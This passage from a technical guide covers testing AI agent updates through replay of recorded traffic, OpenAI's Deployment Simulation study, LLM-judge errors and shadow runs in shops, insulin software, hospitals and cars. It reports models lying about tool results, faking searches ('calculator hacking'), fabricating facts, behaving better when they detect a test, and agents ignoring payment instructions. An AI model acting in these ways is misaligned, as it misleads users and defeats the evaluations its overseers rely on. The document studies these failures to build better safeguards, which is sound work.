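The champion's recorded score can rise even if nothing improves. Suppose a harness completes 41% of tasks on average and all 30 challengers are exact copies of it. On 100 independent cases, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the champion keeps the score that won its promotion, as in Wei and colleagues' published algorithm, its recorded score will end up as the highest of the 31, which is about 51% on average, or 10 points above the harness's true average.

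With ten cases and a true success rate of 30%, the highest score in a campaign would average about 61% and would reach 70% or more by chance alone in about 28% of campaigns. The rise from 30% to 70% in the ten-case campaign is therefore weak evidence of improvement. These calculations somewhat overstate the effect of luck if some tasks always succeed or always fail. With 100 cases, a score would almost never rise from 41% to 60% by chance, which is consistent with the gain on held-out tasks in that campaign.

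An inflated score also makes later promotions harder, because each challenger has to beat the champion's luckiest result. A loop can then stall even when some challengers are better than the champion. Moll and colleagues avoid this by rerunning their current library alongside every challenger, which allows its recorded score to fall.

This inflation does not affect scores on held-out cases. In the five-case campaign, the training score doubled in the third round and never fell in the remaining 27 rounds. Wei and colleagues tested five harnesses from that campaign on held-out cases, and all five did worse than the original.

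## Replaying recorded traffic through the challenger

The experiments above used cases that researchers had built or selected. A developer with a live service also has records of real requests, and can run both versions on them before the challenger acts for any customer. The results depend on which records the developer includes and on how much of a recorded conversation still makes sense when a different version answers.

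### Building the replay set

The shop needs several kinds of case. A uniform random sample, in which every recorded request is equally likely to be chosen, shows how often each version goes wrong in ordinary service. Past incidents, such as a doctored receipt that once got through, show whether an old fault has returned. The shop has to collect rare high-stakes cases, such as very large refunds and hijacked accounts, separately because a uniform sample contains hardly any.

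*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed test suite of core workflows and earlier failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, search result ranking or underlying documents change. The comparison ignores differences in wording and flags broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal.

The developer has to score these parts separately. In this invented example, the total points the wrong way:

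| Part of the replay set | Cases | Champion's false commits | Challenger's false commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 800 | 8 | 16 |
| Past incidents | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| High-stakes cases | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 28 |

The total falls by almost half, but the rate in ordinary traffic doubles from 1% to 2%. At 100,000 requests a month, that is about 1,000 more wrong actions. Incidents make up a tenth of the test but a far smaller share of real requests. The set also includes them because the champion once failed them, so a challenger with just as many weaknesses elsewhere would look better on them.

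A developer who wants one overall failure rate can weight each part's rate by its share of real traffic. If fraud attempts are 1% of requests, 2 failures in 100 fraud cases add 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate (2% × 1%). High-stakes cases still need their own pass mark, because a contribution that small is hard to see in the total.

Recorded requests contain names, addresses and sometimes card details, which the developer has to remove. Careless removal can make a test case unusable. For example, if a script blanks out the order number, the agent can no longer find the order. The script should instead put the same invented number in the message and in the test copy of the database.

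Privacy rules also change what the sample represents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. A shop that also excluded conversations with attachments would have no doctored receipts in its sample.

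Recorded traffic also goes out of date. In the same study, the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system prompt changes may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods and concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. Older records still help with seasonal patterns, so a shop that expects many returns after Christmas has reason to keep some of last January's requests.

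The developer should withhold part of each collection from everyone who writes challengers and from automated loops that read failures and propose fixes. The developer should also keep adding new cases to replace those that a team has used.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams and colleagues tested a form of replay that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the current model's traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
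2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for live service.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to live traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results. None of these categories is a false commit in the sense used here, and the study did not count completed tasks. It therefore tests whether replay can predict rates of harm, which a dominance rule needs,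 but it does not test the rule itself.

The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses hard prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, was right in 7 (54%). These figures pool three model updates and cover only disallowed content, because the hard prompts exist only for that. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

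Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the prediction was no change, which the study counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a much narrower lead for the simulation.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. The results for GPT-5.4 include large successes and large failures. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

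| Category | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. A gate that compared the forecasts with GPT-5.2's live rates would have recorded an improvement in the last two categories, although both got worse.

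Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It had the lower error score in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Its estimates beat those derived from hard prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmed because they had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

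The assumption of no change did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. It would be useless as a gate, since it predicts that every challenger is as safe as the champion. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which is where a gate is needed, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

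A typical error of 1.5-fold is still large for the shop. In the four-version example, the champion made 12 false commits per 1,000 and challenger B made 9, a ratio of only 1.33, so comparing B's replay with the champion's live record could easily reverse their order. Comparing replays of both versions is safer, because errors common to both runs tend to cancel. For example, when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the live rate of harassment fell from 70.4 to 56.0 per 100,000. The simulated rates were only about half as high, but they also fell, from 34.2 to 29.2. The errors do not cancel if they differ between the two versions, for instance because only one uses a tool that the replay reproduces badly.

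### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs technically from live service or because people talk to the new model differently. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running it on conversations from its own deployment.

| Comparison | Source of error it isolates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own traffic, against its live rate | The replay environment |
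| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, against its replay on its own | The change in conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, against its live rate | Both together |

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is right by accident. For GPT-5.4, the worst errors came mainly from the environment. With a technically perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the live system, and report that they have since addressed this.

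A team can check the replay environment before every release by replaying the champion on its own recent traffic. The champion's live rate is already known, so any gap between the replayed rate and the live rate comes from a fault in the replay.

Replay of this kind also misses rare behaviour. According to OpenAI, it could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The search for new types of misbehaviour is less sensitive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that the audit would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The audit found none, but after allowing for chance and for several new types, this result covers only types that occur in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. A retrospective run on GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release, but this is only one example, and the fault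 was fairly common.

OpenAI uses the forecasts to inform people's decisions about mitigations and releases, not as an automatic gate. It describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing. Given the two reversed forecasts in the table, an automatic decision would need at least a direct comparison of both versions in the same replay.

The company's conversations are private, so the researchers also tried a version that outsiders could repeat. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Replaying WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could learn something from these replays, but not enough to choose between two nearly equal versions.

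### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment, a problem known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. At a promotion gate, a challenger could look safer than the champion only because it is better at spotting tests.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and searched it for any thoughts about oversight.

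| Measure | Live traffic | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76.0% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which are rare in real conversations. This is good evidence that replayed chats look like live ones to GPT-5.2. The same may not be true for newer models, or for agents whose tools behave oddly in a replay.

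By September 2026, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what the model's alignment results can show. Apollo, an outside evaluator, also found low rates of misbehaviour but said that they "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", Transformer reported. A developer should therefore measure awareness in both versions and distrust a safety gain that comes with a rise in awareness.

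### Why recorded runs go wrong for agents

Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, so the recorded conversation up to that point is still valid. But an agent's work usually takes many steps. Suppose the champion asked a customer for the order number, and the customer replied "48213". If the challenger asks for a photo of the damage instead, "48213" doesn't answer its request. After the challenger's first different action, the rest of the recording is no longer a valid continuation of its conversation.

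Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon this happens. Two language models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, worked as agents on software repairs. Gonuguntla stopped each run at 30% or 70% of its length, rebuilt the files as they were at that point, and let the other model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point, because a model may not take the same steps twice.

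After a switch at 30%, the new model's very first action differed from the record in about three-quarters of runs.

| Switch at 30% of the run | First action differs, other model | First action differs, same model | Recorded steps still valid, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 73.9% | 35.2% | 3.2% |
| Large model to small | 76.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

After a switch at 70%, 34% to 39% of the remaining steps were still valid. The controls differ so much because the two models ran in different numerical formats, and the small one rarely produced exactly the same output twice, even with random sampling turned off.

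Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that uses the second model's own recorded attempt at the same task to predict the result of a switch, without any new runs. The predictions were correct in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every attempt failed. The shortcut predicted two successes that did not occur and missed all three that did, so always predicting failure would have been right in two more cases.

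The models solved at most 3% of tasks on their own, so these five cases are weak evidence of how often replay would choose the wrong version of a capable agent. The evidence on divergence, which concerns switches in the middle of a task, is stronger because it does not depend on the models solving the tasks. A developer can avoid much of the problem by running the challenger from the start with working tools, rather than feeding it the champion's recorded results.

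### Cases that the champion kept out of the record

The champion also influences which cases the developer can replay. Suppose the shop's agent handles refunds up to £200 and passes larger ones to staff, and an update would raise the limit to £500. The agent's records contain only small refunds, so if the challenger makes false commits in 1% of those, replay gives a rate of 1%. If one request in ten is for a larger refund and the challenger makes false commits in 6% of those, the true rate is 1.5% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%).

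To avoid this, the developer should draw the sample where requests arrive, before any rule decides who handles them. Staff's decisions can then serve as an answer key for the larger refunds. Sampling there does not restore conversations that the champion cut short, or show how customers would have behaved if the champion had not refused them. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the conversations of successive GPT-5 models caused only moderate errors, but they warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities.

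Reweighting the old records does not fill the gap, even if both versions have the same tools. Gonuguntla points out that an agent's actions are free text, so the champion had almost no chance of producing most of the challenger's actions.

### Frozen results, simulated tools and resettable environments

When a challenger calls tools during a replay, something must respond to those calls. The ways to do this differ in how they handle a call that the champion never made.

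| Source of tool results | Response to a new call | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen record | None that is valid | Covers only steps that match the record |
| Simulated tool | A model invents a likely result | The result may be believable and false |
| Resettable environment | The restored system really carries out the call | Covers only systems that the developer can restore |

Frozen tool results are useful for testing a model's judgement. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay that gives a new model exactly the tool results from a past investigation, then compares its observations, inferences and verdict with the old ones. A shop could use this to check whether both versions draw the same conclusion from the same delivery record, but not whether the challenger would have looked up that record.

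*Chronicle* (2026) turns incidents into repeatable tests by freezing only part of a run. The developer chooses which steps to run with the new code, and the record supplies the rest. The test also checks the number of calls to each frozen step to detect a changed route. On six recorded failures, these tests rejected every version without the fix and accepted the repaired ones. They also caught deliberately damaged fixes that a fully frozen replay let through. Six failures is a small sample, but any fully frozen replay has this weakness, because the new code cannot fail when the record supplies every step.

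"Replay" can mean very different procedures. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes, three of which inspect the record without rerunning anything. It does not guarantee exact repetition of calls to models that another company hosts, because those models change over time.

Simulated tools can answer calls that were not recorded. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) returns the stored output if a call is identical to a recorded one, uses a language model to answer close variants, and returns an error for anything else. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs. The errors could make a comparison unfair, since a challenger that consults a new source would receive more of them than the champion, whose calls were recorded. The developer should count the rejected calls for each version.

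OpenAI tried simulation on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, because an unreleased model with access to live systems might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. A language model simulated the tools and could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

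That result shows that a model found the sessions believable. Both the simulator and the model that judged it were based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. For example, a simulated bank could convincingly confirm a refund that the real bank would have stopped. A better sign is that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own sessions, misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

An environment that can be reset gives real results. Gonuguntla rebuilt 708 software environments by repeating the recorded commands, and all but one matched the originals exactly. A shop can similarly restore its order database to its state at the time of a request, but it can't restore the bank, the courier or the customer, so it would still need to simulate them. Since errors in the simulations build up over a conversation, the shop could report the two versions' first differing decisions separately from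 what follows.

### Errors of automated judges

Replays produce far more conversations than people can read, so language models usually score them. To validate a grader, the developer compares its labels with careful human reviewers' labels, but the agreement rate is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 1.2% of cases are false commits, a grader that approves everything agrees with perfect reviewers 98.8% of the time.

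*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of correcting for chance agreement. Of 100 items, two graders both pass the same 85, both fail the same 5, and disagree on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but graders with those pass rates would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa divides their 8-point improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, 18 points, which gives only 0.44.

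The validation sample needs enough bad cases too. Jarmak considers a service in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so one miss changes the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. As with the replay set, the developer must then reweight the results before estimating an overall rate.

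Checking forecasts after release does not validate the grader. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release and relied on earlier validation done for OpenAI's system cards. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured live rate even though both are half the true rate.

Selecting by a judge's verdicts makes the judge's errors worse, because it favours answers the judge wrongly accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward and no access to correct answers. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, the gap was much smaller, because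 fewer answers were wrong and a judge can only overrate wrong answers.

The effect does not require training. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 candidate programs for each problem. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 20 percentage points with a single candidate to 59 with 16, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one its judge rates highest is selecting in the same way.

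Adding judges did not solve the problem. After training, a panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to approve, still accepted 55% of the wrong mathematics answers, and an average of 65% over three training runs. When a judge was told to recompute the answer with the candidate's answer in view, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, which Zhou calls committing first.

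Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked the standard settings of eight widely used evaluation packages for this safeguard. None of the 24 relevant configurations had it, and nine used the ineffective recompute instruction. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, then ran a search that repeatedly kept the best-scoring programs. The score combined a judge's rating with tests visible to the search, and held-out tests measured whether the programs worked.

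| Programs with a high score that failed the held-out tests, of 96 | Standard judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging time intervals, two runs | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text, two runs | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the wrongly approved programs all passed the visible tests. The judge described the faulty line and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge commit to its own solution first prevented these wrong approvals because that solution was correct. On the duration task, the judge's solution was wrong, and in one run the search settled on programs exactly as faulty as that solution.

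A larger judge is not always safer. On the interval task, a smaller model with the standard settings wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs. It solved the task itself in all three attempts, while the larger judge solved it in one of three. Gozel's experiment covers four small tasks, two of which showed no effect, but the results suggest that evaluators can quickly check a judge by having it solve a few cases with known answers before trusting it to score others.

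For refunds, the judge would work out the amount due from the order record and the shop's rules before seeing what the agent paid. Staff can test the judge on old cases for which they have established the correct amount, with extra cases of the kinds where the two versions disagree. Where the rules fix the amount exactly, ordinary code can make the comparison without a judge. A doctored receipt would make the code's result wrong as easily as the agent's, so in those cases the correct amount still has to come from someone who has investigated the claim.

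## Running the challenger in shadow on live inputs

Replay relies on old requests and reconstructed systems. A shadow run uses live ones, but only the champion can act on them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 lamp arrived broken. The request then goes through six steps:

1. The service copies the message and gives both copies the same case number.
2. It saves the state of the case, meaning the order, the delivery record and the conversation so far, and gives this state to both versions.
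3. The champion replies and acts as usual.
4. The challenger drafts its own reply and chooses its own action. A stub, which is a stand-in for the payment system, intercepts the payment and records it.
5. The service logs both decisions together with the saved state.
6. A program compares the two actions, and reviewers label the cases in which they differ.

Without the saved state, the champion might refund the lamp before the challenger reads the order. The challenger would then see a completed refund and decline, and the log would show a disagreement unrelated to the challenger's judgement. Researchers comparing three automated driving systems had a similar problem, because even one car on one route encountered different light and traffic on each drive (*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). They moved the comparison to a simulator, disabled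 each system's control of the car and let a script drive it, so that all three systems received the same input.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* guidance on automated workflows advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it, rather than reconstruct it later from logs. It also warns that later edits are not always reliable evidence of the right answer, so teams should record who made each correction and whether that was a person or a program. For example, if a script closes every refund case after 30 days, the closure does not show that the refund was right.

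As in replay, the comparison should ignore differences in wording, but it should count two nearly identical replies as a disagreement if one refunds £40 and the other £400. As with McNemar's test, the disagreements are enough to compare the versions, but not to check whether the challenger stays below an absolute ceiling. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 requests, and the challenger's action is wrong in 20 of these. In a random sample of 500 agreements, reviewers find 5 wrong actions, which suggests about 97 in all 9,700. Most of the challenger's false commits would then be errors that it shares with the champion, such as accepting the same doctored receipts.

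### How side effects leak out of a shadow run

A challenger in shadow can still affect customers if it shares anything with the live service.

| Leak | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate actions | Both versions refund the same lamp | A stub for payments, and no payment credentials for the challenger |
| Shared memory | The challenger writes "refund agreed" in the customer's notes, and the champion reads it | A separate copy of the memory |
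| Shared limits | Both versions query the courier's server, and the champion runs out of permitted calls | A separate allowance, or reuse of the champion's results |
| Reads that change something | Opening a message marks it as read, so staff overlook it | Reads from the saved state |

The separation has to be enforced outside the model, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to make payments but cannot use credentials it doesn't have. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) enforces this separation in hardware. Its software can run on live sensor data in a "ghost mode" while the connections to the steering, brakes and accelerator are electronically separated.

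People can also carry information from the shadow run into the live service. If staff see that the challenger would refuse a claim, they may examine that claim more closely, which can change the champion's results. For the same reason, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires that a shadow-mode system's output stay out of the medical record.

A stub that always reports success makes the payment path look more reliable than it is. GitHub therefore distinguishes staged mode from what it calls shadow evaluation. In staged mode, a workflow shows the changes it would make without making them, as the refund agent does with a stub. In shadow evaluation, the workflow makes the changes in a separate test repository.

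Staged output is usually enough for checking whether the agent decides well. The separate target is for finding faults in how it carries out a decision. For example, if the payment system responds slowly and the agent sends a £40 refund twice, staged output would show one sensible refund, but a test account would show both. GitHub recommends using a separate target to check permissions, simultaneous changes and protection against duplicates. It also advises teams to keep the test target disposable and to treat production as the authoritative record. If a shop's staff began correcting cases in the test copy, the same order would soon have two conflicting histories.

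### Old and new insulin software on the same inputs

*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an update to Trio, open-source software that doses insulin automatically for people with diabetes. The update translated Trio's dosing algorithm from JavaScript to Swift and fixed bugs. From March to December 2025, both versions ran on identical inputs in the live systems of eight users, but the new version did not affect any dose. Whenever the outputs differed by more than a set tolerance, the software saved the complete input for later replay.

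| Part of the algorithm | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin still active in the body | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
| Sensitivity to insulin | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |
| Choice of dose | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |
| Absorption of meals | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |

In total, the versions disagreed in 1,931 of 736,480 runs, or 0.26%. To find the causes, the researchers replayed the saved inputs through intermediate versions of the software, each with a single bug fix or a small group of fixes. The old version sometimes dropped events from the insulin pump's record, and fixing this one bug accounted for 99.7% of the disagreements about active insulin, all of those about meals and 73% of those about sensitivity.

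So the champion was wrong in most of the disagreements. A gate that counted every disagreement as a fault in the challenger would have rejected the update because it fixed a bug.

Some of the disagreements mattered medically. In 95 runs, the versions disagreed on whether the user's active insulin was above or below the normal background amount. A value below that amount makes the algorithm add insulin, which could cause an overdose if the value is wrong.

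The shadow run could not show what would have happened to anyone's blood sugar, because the new version never delivered insulin. To estimate this, Screven and colleagues took the 100 largest disagreements for active insulin and the 100 largest for sensitivity, and simulated the next 24 hours under both versions with 20 glucose patterns from real users. At least 99% of the paired glucose values fell in the two lowest-risk zones of a standard medical error grid, which met the researchers' preset threshold. In a separate simulation of 30 virtual patients, both versions kept glucose in the target range 84.9% of the time.

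Simulation also showed how errors build up, which a shadow run misses because it gives both versions the same fresh input each time. In one simulated day, the old version lost the record of a period when the pump had stopped delivering insulin. Its estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity drifted away from the new version's, and the old version eventually gave an extra half unit of insulin. In another case, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in one intermediate value led to glucose forecasts 83 mg/dL apart.

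Even a correct fix can do harm, because users adjust their settings to the software they have. If the old version underestimates the effect of insulin, users change their settings to compensate, and after the fix those settings cause overdoses. The researchers therefore fixed the calculation of active insulin but kept most known bugs in the parts that make estimates, planning to correct them gradually later. A shadow run can't show how users would adapt to the new version, because they experience only the old one.

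The evidence is limited because all the runs came from only eight users. If a fault never appeared in 736,480 independent runs, the upper limit on its rate would be about 4 in a million. But if a fault depends on the person, for example on an unusual pump setting, the study has only eight independent observations. If a fault affects 5% of users, there is about a 66% chance that no one in a random group of eight would have it (0.95⁸). Even for a fault that affects 31% of users, that chance is 5%. The study is good evidence that the two versions nearly always calculate the same thing for these eight people, but weak evidence about people unlike them.

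### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals run the same kind of test on medical AI and usually call it a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow evaluation" as another name for it. These trials often compare the AI's output with the patient's outcome or a clinician's judgement, rather than with an earlier model's output.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than an unobstructed one. Guessing would score 0.50. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients at the time of their clinic visits, without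 showing its predictions to the treating clinicians.

On 523 observations from 150 patients, the AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped.

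Kwong and colleagues had used this trial to make repairs, so they retrained the model on all the data and ran a second silent trial on 711 observations from 202 other patients. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also used age and side. At the chosen threshold, the model detected at least 97% of obstructed kidneys. But it correctly cleared only 52% to 54% of the others, compared with 69% in the original test, and the AUROC alone would not have shown these extra false alarms.

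Language-model agents can also perform worse in live use. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 older notes, it scored an F₁ of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F₁ combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that the agent flags. In a three-month silent run on 884 new notes, F₁ was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. These live scores also cover the cause of the event and the clinician's certainty about it, but the agent had scored at least 0.92 on each of those in the older notes. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients.

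The silent run produced 31,824 labels, 36 for each note. The labels for one note depend on the same text, so, as with the insulin runs, the total makes the sample look larger than it is.

Many silent trials provide little evidence of whether a system's outputs were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established on site. The review also found no formal guidelines for such trials. The research team has since called for international guidelines, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

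### Shadow mode in cars

Carmakers use shadow mode partly to find useful data. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose it for mass-produced vehicles, as a way to select situations worth collecting. An interviewee in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) describes a related form of online monitoring in which a system receives all the sensor data and "reacts in the background".

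EDGAR, a self-driving car, has four modes that give its driving software increasing control, and the second is a shadow run. In the first mode, the added driving hardware has no power. In the second, called ghost mode, the software processes live sensor data but cannot move the car. In autonomous mode, the software drives on public roads with limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override it. The last mode removes the software limits on acceleration and allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but only in closed test areas. This design shows how engineers separate observation from control, but it doesn't show how well ghost mode predicts safe driving.

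Driving software in shadow has the same problem as the insulin software. If the driving software would have braked and the human driver did not, the sensors record what happened without braking. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a partial remedy. When a safety driver takes over, the platform continues the drive in simulation, where the driving system interacts with simulated traffic, to check whether it would have handled the situation. Takeovers judged unnecessary no longer count against the system, but that judgment depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

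### What a shadow run cannot observe

Running the refund agent's challenger in shadow can't show what its proposed actions would have done, how the customer would have reacted to its reply, or how the rest of the conversation would have gone. In *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, an essay for practitioners, Pan argues that common comparisons ignore these gaps. Teams measure how similar the two replies are, have a model grade the challenger's reply, or ask which reply is better. All three methods judge a single reply, so they miss later effects. For example, a slightly vaguer answer may lead the customer to send two more messages or give up. Pan offers no measurements, but the argument fits evidence from recorded replays that an agent's steps soon stop matching the record.

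The gap makes the safe-completion half of the dominance rule harder to check than the false-commit half. Reviewers can often recognise a would-be false commit from the log, because the refund exceeds the item's price or lacks the required approval. A would-be safe completion depends on events that never took place, namely the bank accepting the payment and the customer having no further problem.

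In this invented example, the champion handles 1,000 live requests with 820 safe completions and 12 false commits. The challenger's shadow results are:

| Challenger's decision | Cases | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the champion in a safe completion | 770 | Safe completion |
| Refund that only the challenger would make, which reviewers consider correct | 30 | Probably a safe completion |
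| Action that reviewers consider wrong | 9 | False commit |
| Handover or refusal | 120 | Neither |
| Different question or answer, after which the record no longer applies | 71 | Unknown |

The challenger could have anywhere from 770 to 871 safe completions and from 9 to 80 false commits. The champion's figures fall within these ranges, so the shop can't tell whether the challenger passes. If reviewers had found 15 wrong actions, the shop could have rejected it immediately, because the unknown cases could only add to that number. A shadow run is therefore better at rejecting challengers than at approving them. Pan likewise requires a clean shadow run before promotion but doesn't treat it as a reason to promote.

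Developers can narrow the ranges in two ways. When the champion hands a case to staff, the staff's decision can show whether the challenger's refund would have been right. When a conversation breaks off, Pan suggests having a language model play the customer for the next few turns, though a simulated customer may be more patient than a real one.

The kidney study did not have this difficulty, because a kidney is obstructed or not whatever the model predicts. Clinicians who had not seen the predictions later decided whether to operate, and those decisions provided labels for both the model's correct and incorrect predictions. But this design can't show whether patients would do better if clinicians used the model. *AI as an intervention* describes silent trials as a way to measure an outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For the shop, such an outcome might be agreement between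 the challenger's refund and the one staff would have paid.

The silent run did not show how people would use the agent, so Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate randomised crossover study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without its help. With the agent, the median time per note fell by 43.5%, and reviewers agreed with one another more often. They were also more likely to get every label in a case right, but the accuracy of their severity grades did not change significantly.

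### How long to run

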